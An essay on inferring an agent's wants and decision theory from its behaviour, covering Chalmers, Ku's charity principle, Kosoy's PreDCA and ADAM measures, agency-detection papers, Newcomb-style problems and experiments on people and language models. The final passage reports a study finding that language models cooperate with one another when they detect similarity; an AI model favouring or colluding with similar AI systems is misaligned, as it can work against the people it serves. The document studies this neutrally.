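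A fake system can still satisfy Chalmers's definition, but only by growing exponentially. Each part has to record the previous state of every other part, so a system with three parts triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers concluded that no physically realistic system could satisfy the definition this way. He still thought the definition should exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he left the problem open.

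The requirement of separate regions may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory moves the same item of data around, so no fixed region holds it. Brains could be a harder case, because Yudkowsky expected the parts that work like probabilities and the parts that work like utilities to overlap. If they do, a strict test might find that Mara has neither. But if the test allows any overlap at all, the lookup table passes again. Chalmers suggests testing for a more complex automaton first and then relating it mathematically to the simpler one. For Mara, someone would have to work out which relations between the two are acceptable, and this seems to merit more attention than the rock does.

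Preferring compressed descriptions helps rule out the cruder spurious implementations. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that by Putnam's logic, even a list of consecutive integers implements any computation, with the number N standing for step N. The mapping merely lists the steps of the computation, so using it saves nothing if its length counts as part of the description. Ku's preference for compression would count against such a mapping if she includes its length.

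After Chalmers's reply, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker claim in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states it goes through on one run. He is arguing against the view that running a program is enough for having psychological states. His claim has some appeal for consciousness, because it is strange to think that what someone feels now depends on connections in her brain that she isn't using. It is less of a threat to an account of wants, because Fred and Greta differ in what they would have done after learning where the diamond was, and a trace of one choice leaves that out.

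### Does charity bring the assumptions back?

Even a strict isomorphism test allows some unwelcome readings of the maximiser. Suppose an observer reads its stored utilities as −10 for coffee and −4 for tea, and reads the part that picks the higher score as picking the lower one. On this reading, the machine hates coffee more than tea, yet chooses whichever direction has the lower expected utility. When the credence is 0.9, the scores are −9.4 for left and −4.6 for right, so the machine goes left, as before. The observer would also correctly predict that every choice will reverse if the engineer swaps the utilities. Each part of the algorithm still corresponds to a separate part of the machine, and the description is hardly any longer.

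An observer could also swap the drinks in the interpretation, so that the machine values tea at 10 and has a credence of 0.9 that the tea is on the left. Ku's account of reference can exclude this reading. If the best explanation takes the symbol to stand for whatever causes the sensor's signal, and coffee causes it, then the symbol stands for coffee. Reference can't exclude the reading with the minus signs, because they don't change what the symbols stand for. Ku's procedure excludes that reading by the principle of charity, since the reversed machine is as bad as possible at getting what it wants and the procedure prefers the reading on which the machine does well.

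So Ku does need an assumption about how well agents reason, as Armstrong and Mindermann said any observer would. But she needs this assumption, charity, only to choose among accounts that already match the causal structure of a brain. An observer can also interpret Mara charitably and still conclude that she makes mistakes. If one part of her brain compares drinks and another adds a bonus for whichever drink the waiter mentions first, the observer can see both parts and doesn't have to treat the bonus as something she wants.

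Ku could deny that charity is an extra assumption. She describes her method as combining Chalmers's account of implementation with Dennett's intentional stance, and she holds that physical states really are wants when they play the right role. If part of that role is to produce sensible choices, the reversed reading is false by definition. Donald Davidson (1974), quoted in the lecture slides *what are preferences*, took a related view of beliefs and meanings. He thought a single theory had to supply both together, as decision theory does with probabilities and utilities. In a separate discussion of consciousness, Ku argued that we would need a compelling reason to interpret someone as speaking falsely nearly all the time when another interpretation makes much of what she says true.

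This seems right for the minimiser, since it is hard to see what would make it true that a creature hated everything it reliably sought. It is a less convincing answer to a commenter who asked for whom the chosen account is supposed to be the better explanation. A being that knew every particle in Mara's brain could predict her without mentioning wants. Ku's AI has a model that detailed, so compression and charity can't be there to help it predict her. They define which description counts as Mara's wants, and that definition has to be justified on grounds other than prediction.

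The definition must also specify how to weigh the criteria against one another. Suppose one account describes Mara's brain in 1,000,000 bits and implies that 5 per cent of her choices are mistakes, while another takes 1,000,050 bits and implies that 1 per cent are. The definition selects the second account if avoiding one percentage point of mistakes is worth more than 12.5 bits, and the first otherwise. The two accounts may differ on whether she likes the drink that the waiter mentioned first, and nothing in her brain determines how many bits a percentage point is worth.

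## Inferring goals by asking what a system is unusually good at achieving

Ku's definition does not specify how to weigh simplicity against mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a rule with a fixed trade-off. Her rule gives a goal more weight the simpler it is to describe and the fewer randomly chosen policies would serve it at least as well as the agent's own policy does. Adding one bit to a goal's description lowers its weight as much as doubling the share of such policies.

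A spectator could work out the object of chess in roughly this way by watching a strong player. The player repeatedly traps the other side's king, which few random players would do, and this goal has a short description. The player's games also end with particular arrangements of pawns, which random players would reach just as rarely, but a list of those arrangements is much longer.

### Description length

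K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the measure of program length that Armstrong and Mindermann used. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Switching to a different programming language changes these figures by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

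A simplicity prior turns description lengths into probabilities. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the probability of getting a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. The prior probability of x is the total probability of all the programs that output x, and the shortest ones contribute most of it.

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The second program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. An observer can still find upper limits on K(x) by running more and more programs and noting the shortest that has printed x so far. But a shorter one may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. Simplicity priors are uncomputable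 for the same reason. So Kosoy's rule, like Ku's, defines an answer but gives no practical way to find it.

### Comparing an agent with random policies

Kosoy's rule is part of PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for how an advanced AI could identify its user and find out what she wants. For an agent with a known policy, the weight of a utility function U is proportional to

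2^(−K(U)) ÷ (the probability that a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent's policy)

The fetching machines from the previous section make a small test case. A policy picks one of two boxes for each of four combinations of signals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. Suppose all 16 are equally likely, and the sensor and the warnings are always right. Both machines then get the coffee in all four situations, and no other policy does. The description lengths below are invented, except for the four bits needed to specify one policy out of 16. The second goal adds two bits to those four for "reward following it".

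| Goal | Bits | Policies that do at least as well | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coffee | 3 | 1 in 16 | 2 | 73% |
| Do exactly what this machine does | 6 | 1 in 16 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Nothing matters | 1 | 16 in 16 | 0.5 | 18% |

The weight for coffee is 1/8 ÷ 1/16 = 2. The goal of doing exactly what the machine does is just as hard to achieve by luck but takes longer to describe. The all-indifferent goal is the easiest to describe, but every policy serves it equally well, so the machine's behaviour is no evidence for it.

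The rule also deals with the minimiser. If "avoid the coffee" takes four bits, its weight is only 1/16, because all 16 policies avoid coffee at least as well as the machine's own. Like Ku's principle of charity, the rule is based on the assumption that agents tend to be good at getting what they want.

### When the agent makes mistakes

In a case this small, one mistake can change the answer. If the engineer changes one entry in the lookup table, the machine gets the coffee in three situations out of four. Five policies do at least that well, so the weight for coffee falls to 1/8 ÷ 5/16 = 0.4. That is below the all-indifferent goal's weight of 0.5, so the observer would conclude that the machine is most likely indifferent to every outcome.

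More situations help. A machine that gets the coffee in 30 situations out of 40 makes mistakes at the same rate, but only about one random policy in 900 does as well, so coffee now has a weight of more than 100. An agent can therefore make many mistakes and still reveal its goal, if it does better than chance across many different situations.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to handle. Suppose a 15-bit program describes everything the machine does in the 40 situations, including its mistakes. A goal that rewards the machine for following that program takes 17 bits to describe. Only one of the 2⁴⁰ policies matches the program, so the goal has a weight of 2²³, or over eight million. A reader of a summary of PreDCA raised the same problem about people. If someone makes more choices than there are bits in a description of her brain, the rule seems to imply that she only wants to act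 as her brain does.

Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, as Kosoy has suggested, removes the difficulty. The machine's own policy then has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵ instead of 2⁻⁴⁰, and the weight of copying it falls back to 0.25. Each bit in the policy's description now counts once against the copying goal and once in its favour, so the weight stays at 0.25 however the machine behaves. If one random program in 128 gets the coffee in at least 30 situations, the weight for coffee is 16, which is again higher than the weight for copying.

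### Agents with false beliefs

Fred is a harder case, because he wants the diamond but picks the empty box due to a false belief. An observer who applies the rule by scoring policies on their actual results will favour Greta's goal over Fred's, since his choice perfectly achieves hers. More observation would not help if Fred had false beliefs of this kind in every situation.

Kosoy was fairly confident that some formula of this type is correct, but she described this one as a best guess after a short time thinking about it. She gave a different measure in *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of her research programme. It allows for the agent's beliefs and is called ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. For every pair of a utility function U and a prior M, which stands for the agent's starting beliefs about its surroundings, one finds the simplest policy that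 would do at least as well as the agent's by the standards of that pair. The pair's score is

K(that policy) − K(U, M)

and the agent's level of agency is the highest score that any pair achieves. In other words, an agent is highly agentic if a short account of its wants and beliefs explains a performance that no short program could match. The goal of doing exactly what the agent does gets about zero, because the only policy that does as well is the agent's own, and the goal is about as long as that policy.

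An observer can now credit Fred with believing that the diamond is in A, but can equally credit him with Greta's wish and belief, using a description of nearly the same length. Kosoy acknowledges the general problem in a footnote, noting that some ways of changing the utility function and the prior together leave the decision problem unchanged. She suggests trying to recover only their product. As with Mara's bets on the weather, the product is enough to predict an agent's choices but not to work out its volition.

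ADAM can also underrate very capable agents. A reader of Kosoy's overview pointed out that programs which search explicitly for the best action can be short. For example, a program could play chess by trying every line of play. If the object and rules of the game take 2,000 bits and the search takes another 1,000, the whole policy takes at most 3,000, so that goal can never score more than 1,000 bits, even if the program plays perfectly. Kosoy agreed that this matters and said she regards the present version as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count running time as well as length, because a short program that needs longer than the age of the universe to choose a move can't compete with a good player.

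Kosoy expects an observer to recover a utility function more or less perfectly only as the agency measure grows without limit. But an agent at that limit is already doing as well as it can, so it needs no help. For any real agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of having a helper pursue it more skilfully. Kosoy's answer is to give the helper some other advantage, such as more actions to choose from, better information or a faster computer. If Fred's friend can see into the boxes, for example, he could do better than Fred even if he is slightly wrong about how much Fred likes diamonds.

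Some critics object that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that "the centre of mass of the sun" isn't perfectly well defined either, since there is no exact fact about which particles belong to the sun, yet astronomers use the idea without trouble. She adds that anyone who asks which AI design would be good for us already assumes that we have values. Astronomers can use the idea because every reasonable way of drawing the sun's edge puts the centre in nearly the same place. The comparison is less reassuring for Hanson's shopper, who buys foreign goods and votes to ban them, because two reasonable accounts of what he wants differ widely.

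### Which computations the world runs

The discussion so far has assumed that someone has already identified the agent and listed what it observes and does. Oesterheld (2016) pointed out that models that separate the agent from its environment in advance leave open which objects in a physical world have a utility function, and what that function is. He proposed a Bayesian answer, using cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules) as simple worlds without this separation.

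Kosoy and Alexander Appel's answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory about which computations the physical world runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes it as a formal version of the view that something exists if a particular computation is running somewhere in the universe. A hypothesis in this theory covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. One can test whether the world is running a program by asking whether the world would look different if the program's output were different.

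Under one hypothesis, a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two cases overlap by 0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", or 0.3 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the world is not running the program is at most this overlap, so here the world is running it with probability at least 0.7. The theory never rules out that a program is running, because some unexamined detail might depend on it.

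The test works only if the hypothesis doesn't fix the outputs in advance. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't ask how the world would look if it were 5. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, the theory more or less implies that every program is always running. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by using sets of probability distributions, so a hypothesis need not assign a single probability to an output.

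PreDCA combines this test with the measure of agency. The AI works out which programs were already running before it was switched on, and which of them are agents. It then looks for its "precursors", the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, and perhaps her cat, which could have bitten through the power cable. To pick out the user, the AI can look for the precursor with whom it has the closest two-way influence, such as someone who reads everything it displays while a camera records her. It pursues the goals the user had before it started, so it has no incentive to change what she wants, unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's example that alters its programmer.

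This approach relies less on outward behaviour than the example of the 16 policies suggests. Kosoy counts an agent's use of its own computing equipment as part of its policy, along with its visible acts, and she speculates that some of a person's inner mental life would count too. If the maximiser's calculations about coffee and tea are part of its policy, the maximiser and the lookup table have different policies after all.

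The original theory also restricted what an agent could want. Its "monotonicity principle" required that an agent never be worse off because the universe runs more computations. This made the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome and meant that creating another, separate world could never make things worse. Many people would rather a world of constant torture did not exist, but the theory could not attribute that preference to them. Kosoy and Appel called this odd and listed several possible responses, including accepting it. Kosoy has since added a note to her 2023 overview saying that they have a "seemingly satisfactory solution". She has also renamed most of the parts. PreDCA became physicalist superimitation and then computational superimitation, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is now formal computational realism.

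### Testing whether a system is an agent at all

Asking what a system wants presupposes that it wants something. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's distinction between physical and intentional explanations into a choice between two kinds of description. A "device" description specifies a system's outputs for each input, while an "agent" description specifies a function that the system optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description, given the system's behaviour. The paper demonstrates the method on an object moving around a small grid.

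In a simplified version of the comparison, a dot makes ten moves through a winding maze and stops at a dead end. Under the agent description, the dot takes the shortest route to one of 50 equally likely squares, so these moves have a probability of 1/50. Under the device description, there is a one-half chance that the dot always moves in one direction, chosen from four, and a one-half chance that each square has its own random direction. The ten moves then have a probability of ½ × (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in two million, so they are about 42,000 times more probable under the agent description. If the dot had instead slid ten squares to the right across an open grid and stopped at the wall, the probability would be about 1/8 under the device description and still 1/50 under the agent description, so the dot would more likely be a device.

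Orseau and colleagues base the verdict only on behaviour, so the lookup table and the maximiser must get the same verdict. Experiments on the system can reveal more. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, an engineer could rewire the fetching machines so that "left" brings the right-hand box. Given the new wiring diagram, the maximiser would recalculate and change its moves, while the table, which can't use the diagram, would carry on as before. However, a larger table with entries for both arrangements would seem to meet the definition.

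The paper has three algorithms. The first turns experimental results into a causal graph that includes the rule by which each variable responds to the others. The second identifies which variables in that graph are decisions and which are the utilities they serve, and the third converts the result back into a causal graph. The paper proves the algorithms correct in three theorems, which is an advantage over a test based on a hunch about what looks purposeful. But the experimenter still has to choose which variables to measure and be able to intervene on them, which is easy with a machine that fetches drinks and much harder with Mara.

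### Goals that the agent serves equally well

An agent may serve two goals equally well. Suppose that whenever the fetching machine has had a choice, the coffee was in a white cup and the tea in a blue one. Then "get the coffee" and "get the white cup" have the same rarity, and only their description lengths can separate them. If "get the white cup" takes two bits to describe and "get the coffee" takes three, the white cup gets twice the weight. A programming language with a shorter word for coffee could reverse the order.

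Kosoy admits that there is no standard way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, and that the answer would depend on the language. She expects the answer for highly agentic systems to be more stable. This seems right when the alternative is that the system is indifferent, since a large enough gap in performance outweighs the effect of changing languages. Greater skill doesn't help with the cups, because a more skilful machine would serve both goals better by the same amount. Telling those goals apart would require putting the coffee in a blue cup and seeing what the machine does.

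Even the complete policy of a perfect agent can fail to determine its utility function. In 2023, Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is optimal for two computable utility functions under the same prior, the two must agree locally. This means that among courses of events that are similar enough, one function is the other with a different unit and zero point. A reader questioned this with the example of a program that plays Go, whose winning strategy shouldn't change if the value of some bizarre board position went from −1 to −1.01. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, because one can take any utility function and set it to zero after an action that the agent never takes. Another reader then found a different kind of counterexample, in which both functions depend only on how long an opening run of events lasts. Kosoy thinks that a weaker version might still be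 true.

Mara always orders coffee when she can. In her case, the altered function treats every outcome of ordering tea as worthless. If a cafe had run out of coffee, an assistant relying on this function would have no reason to bring her tea instead of nothing. The altered function takes a few more bits to describe than the original, so Kosoy's rule favours the original, but only by the weight it gives to those extra bits.

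## Which decision theory a choice in Newcomb's problem reveals

Kosoy's rule and Ku's principle of charity both assume that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. To apply either, an observer has to tell good choices from bad ones, and decision theories differ on which choice is good in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Mara takes only the opaque box. Under EDT, this is a good choice for someone who wants money, but under CDT she needlessly gave up $1,000, so a charitable observer using CDT might start to wonder whether she wanted the $1,000 at all.

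So the observer has to assume a decision theory, or infer one along with the agent's wants. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes this explicit in a formal model with one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for her beliefs about her situation. Together these variables determine her act, which is all the observer sees.

### How accurate the predictor must be

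Let p be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box as for people who take both. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

- Opaque box only: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under EDT, taking one box scores higher than taking both when the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005. At 90 per cent accuracy, the scores are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. An EDT agent therefore takes one box even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss, rather than nearly infallible as in the usual story.

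CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the predictor's accuracy p, because it uses the same probability that the million is in the box whichever act the agent chooses.

EDT recommends taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy p is above ½ + K/(2M), where K is the amount in the small box and M is the amount the opaque box may hold. If K is a tenth of M, for example, the predictor has to be right more than 55 per cent of the time.

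### Four accounts of the same one-boxer

At least four accounts fit Mara's choice:

- She follows EDT and wants money. She leaves the small box because taking it would be a sign that the opaque box is empty.
- She follows FDT and wants money. She gives the answer that would be best if her decision computation gave it everywhere, including in the predictor's forecast.
- She follows CDT and dislikes the small box. Perhaps she thinks the $1,000 is stolen and would pay more than that to avoid touching it.
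- She follows CDT and wants money, but suspects that she is a simulation which the predictor is running to find out what the real Mara will do.

The observer could keep adding money to the small box and see when the agent starts taking both boxes. Suppose she switches once the small box holds more than $800,000. EDT and FDT can explain this if she thinks the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, because (2 × 0.9 − 1) × $1,000,000 is $800,000. CDT can explain it if avoiding the small box is worth $800,000 to her, or if her credence in being a simulation is 4/9. The observer can't tell from her switching point which of these three quantities it measures.

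He learns more by changing how the opaque box gets its contents.

| Account of Mara | A coin toss fills the opaque box | The predictor uses only statistics about people like her |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, wants money | Both boxes | Opaque only |
| FDT, wants money | Both boxes | Depends on what counts as running her decision computation |
| CDT, dislikes the small box | Opaque only | Opaque only |
| CDT, may be a simulation | Both boxes | Both boxes |

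If a coin toss decides what is in the opaque box, Mara's choice is no longer evidence about its contents, and nobody has a reason to simulate her. Only a dislike of the small box would still make her leave it. Her reason for leaving it also affects how to help her. If someone slipped the small box's $1,000 into her bag on the way out, she would be pleased if she wants money but upset if she thinks it is stolen.

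An observer could still say that she dislikes the small box only when a predictor is involved. This tailors her preferences to her behaviour, as does assuming that she finds whatever she does rewarding. Ruling it out requires assuming that $1,000 is worth the same to her no matter who filled the boxes, much as Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same in every state.

### Suspecting that one is a simulation

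The simulation account sounds far-fetched, but the calculation behind it is simple. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, assumes that a detailed simulation of someone's thoughts would itself be conscious, so Mara can't tell from her own experience whether she is the real player. If she is real, leaving the small box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, deciding to leave it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real Mara's box. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. CDT then recommends one box if

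s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which is true whenever s is above 1/1001. If s is one half, taking one box is better by $499,500.

This works only if a simulated Mara would care about the real Mara's money. The simulation will presumably end soon after she decides, so she could not use the money herself. If she wouldn't care, only the case in which Mara is real matters to her choice, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is sure which she is. That is plausible, but the account still requires that Mara care about someone very like her as well as want money.

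The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes one who is right 75 per cent of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

Philosophers disagree about how likely Mara should think it is that she is the simulation. "Halfers" say that finding herself in front of the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin. Tails keeps its probability of 1/2, which she splits between the real and the simulated Mara, so she has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" count one Mara on heads and two on tails, and give each of the three a probability of 1/3. Both answers are far above 1/1001.

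Cooper and colleagues also prove that this reinterpretation works for a large class of problems. In these problems, CDT permits the policy that an agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began, if she has suitable beliefs about which copy of herself she is. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

In one example with twins, if the first twin cooperates with probability p, the second cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The second twin would cooperate with this probability if they ran three simulations of the first, then copied the majority choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. The second twin has to choose on two occasions, so there would be six simulations. The first twin then gives a probability of only 1/7 to being the real twin rather than a simulation, and CDT can recommend the policy that she would have committed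 to.

An observer can therefore often redescribe someone who seems to follow FDT as a follower of CDT with odd beliefs about where she is. The proofs require the other party's behaviour to change smoothly with the agent's probabilities. If that behaviour can change abruptly, there are cases in which no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes CDT always permit the best policy. A simpler objection to redescribing ordinary people this way is that few of them have ever wondered whether they are simulations.

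### A predictor that could exist

Neal's main aim is to describe a version of Newcomb's problem that could really happen. The predictor groups people by traits such as education, height and place of birth, and knows how often people in each group take one box. In one example, 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's group, she is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. By randomising some forecasts, she can be equally accurate about both, at up to 77 per cent, which is well above EDT's threshold.

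People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to use some deception to get her statistics. She puts a sample of people through the problem, with fake evidence that she is already accurate, and records what they choose. If she can't predict their choices as accurately as she claimed, she tries again with a new sample and a more modest claim, until the claim is true. This would be expensive and unethical, but it needs no new technology.

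With such a predictor, EDT's recommendation depends on how much Mara knows. Neal discusses a philosophy student whom the predictor asked only whether she studied philosophy. If the student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out that her opaque box is probably empty before she decides. Her choice is then no longer evidence about what the box contains, so EDT also recommends taking both. An observer who sees her take both boxes can't conclude that she follows CDT.

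Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational whenever the predictor relies on statistics. He supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Suppose Mara knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of people take one box, and thinks these equally likely. If she considers herself typical, deciding to take one box raises her credence that the opaque box is full from 0.5 to 0.8, so EDT recommends taking one box. But since everyone's opaque box has the same contents, people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

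For the impersonal version, this is a good reply to the argument that one-boxers end up rich. In the standard version they do end up richer on average, so Neal needs a further step. If Mara knew exactly which facts about her background had influenced both her choice and the forecast, she would take both boxes, whatever those facts were. He concludes that she should take both without knowing them. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, rejects this kind of inference. Her choice is evidence about the box only until she learns the facts, so he sees nothing wrong with her choosing differently before and after.

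Whoever is right, an agent who reasons as Neal recommends takes both boxes when the predictor uses statistics and one box when it simulates her, and she follows CDT in both cases. Her choices therefore reveal her theory only to someone who knows how she thinks each predictor works.

### Four problems compared

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent, on seeing it, to leave the small box. If the agent sees the million, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does whenever the agent already knows what the boxes hold. FDT recommends leaving the small box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate the average winnings when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. People who would take both boxes get $11,000, because they rarely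 see the million, while people who would leave the small box if the other were full get $990,010.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players run the same decision-making program. Each can cooperate by giving the other $1,000,000 or defect by taking $1,000 for herself. These payoffs are like those in Newcomb's problem. The smoking lesion problem replaces the gene in the tobacco industry's story with a lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the most successful agent as one who takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem.

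| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Pairs it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Opaque only | Opaque only | CDT and EDT, CDT and FDT |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | EDT and CDT, EDT and FDT |
| Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | Leave the small box | FDT and CDT, FDT and EDT |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | CDT and EDT, CDT and FDT |

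If Mara wants only money for herself and is sure she is the real player, her choices in the two versions of Newcomb's problem are enough to identify which of the three theories she follows. Without those assumptions, a CDT follower may choose exactly as an FDT follower would. She leaves the small box in both versions if she thinks the $1,000 is stolen, or if she suspects that she is a simulation looking at a simulated million. The twin problem doesn't identify her theory either, because a CDT follower might cooperate out of affection for her twin. Cooperating costs her $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000, so she only has to value her twin's money at more than a thousandth of her own.

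Other problems have the same weakness. In *Egan and Agents*, Dohrn discusses the philosopher Andy Egan's case of Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he badly wants to live and is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −100, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.02, but it would be 0.9 if he pressed. Pressing has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 under CDT, which recommends it, and 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 under EDT, which recommends against it. An observer who sees Paul walk away might conclude that he follows EDT. But CDT would also recommend not pressing if Paul's initial credence that he is a psychopath were above 1/11, or if he objected to killing people.

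### Graphs that include the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to show where the theories differ. In a graph of Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the decision each have an arrow to the payoff. This graph alone doesn't explain why the forecast usually matches the decision, since neither causes the other.

A "mechanised" graph adds a variable for the mechanism behind each original variable. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does given what she sees. An arrow runs from the rule to her decision. Another runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the forecast, because a good predictor forecasts what the rule will produce.

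One can then ask two kinds of question about a variable. Conditioning on it means asking what else one should expect on learning its value. Intervening on it means setting its value from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it. With U for the payoff and D for the decision, two of the theories calculate:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, what the agent sees]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), what the agent sees]

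Here, E is the expected value and "do" marks an intervention. Under EDT, Mara's decision is evidence about her rule, and her rule is evidence about the forecast. Under CDT, the intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no evidence about the forecast. Under FDT, the intervention is on the rule itself and Mara doesn't condition on what she sees, so she counts the rule's effect on the forecast even when she is looking at the million.

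The graphs also show that there are more than three possible theories. An agent could use conditioning or ordinary physical causation to evaluate decision rules instead of single acts, ignoring what she currently sees. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories "updateless". Updateless CDT takes only the large box in both the standard and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, but it defects against a twin because physically changing one player's rule doesn't change the other's.

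Updateless EDT makes the same choices as FDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem and in the twin problem. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories differ only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. So an observer has to rely on the lesion problem to tell them apart.

### The tickle defence

Many defenders of EDT say that it recommends smoking too, in which case smoking doesn't show an observer which theory the agent follows. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", the agent can notice the craving before she decides. Smoking then gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer. Take the earlier figures, on which smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and suppose that, given her craving, her chance of cancer is 80 per cent whether or not she smokes. Smoking scores 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining scores −8, so EDT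 recommends smoking.

As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, the philosopher Ellery Eells held that a common cause can affect a person's acts only through her beliefs and desires. If so, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the common cause from what she does. His version of EDT therefore also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so taking both boxes wouldn't show that someone follows CDT.

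Neal tries to restore the lesion test with a lesion that affects people's decision rules instead of their desires. Everyone wants to smoke and knows about the lesion, but people who have it are more likely to follow CDT. No craving reveals the lesion before the decision, so deciding to smoke is itself evidence of having it, and EDT recommends abstaining. On a mechanised graph, an arrow now runs from the lesion to the decision rule. FDT cuts that arrow by intervening on the rule, so it still recommends smoking, while updateless EDT conditions on the rule and recommends abstaining.

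Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would have to encourage smoking even among people who have never heard of it, and the two theories don't disagree about what those people should do. Neal answers that we can imagine everybody has heard of it. Eells had a different objection, that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion couldn't influence which rule they use. Neal points out that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so some of them must be mistaken. Neal's case seems coherent, but an observer would struggle to find anyone in it.

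### What people and language models choose

Much of people's one-boxing in a real version of the problem fits none of the three theories. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people. In the first two, one box always held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing. When participants believed that an AI system had predicted their choice, between 41 and 45 per cent left the dollar and took only the other box. When they believed that a random device had filled the box, between 15 and 26 per cent still left the dollar. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes in the random case, so those people either wanted something other than money or made a mistake. If the same share of the AI groups would have left the dollar even without a prediction, such people make up between about a third and two thirds of the one-boxers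 in those groups.

EDT doesn't easily explain the rest. At these stakes, it recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. In the second study, participants in the AI groups thought on average that the system would match their choice about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, the expected value of taking one box is $1.86, and that of taking both is $2.14. Some individuals must have expected the system to be more accurate, but the people who took one box didn't give significantly higher estimates than the people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that some participants treated their choice as carrying out what the system had already foreseen.

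Language models give a different pattern. The online post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* tested models current in early 2026 and found that they take one box and smoke. FDT is the only theory in the table of four problems that gives both answers, but an agent could also reach them by using EDT with the tickle defence, or by using CDT and suspecting that it is in a simulation. A model's answers may also differ from what it would do. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes results for a benchmark that scores models on 407 decision-theory questions with correct answers. Questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing, don't count towards the score.

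*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity can lead language models to cooperate with one another. EDT and FDT can explain this without concern for the other player, because a similar player is likely to make the same choice. CDT can explain it if a model values the payoffs of systems like itself. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting a model give up some of its payoff to benefit a copy that has no choice to make. A CDT follower that cares about its copies would give, but an EDT or FDT follower that values only its own payoff would keep everything.

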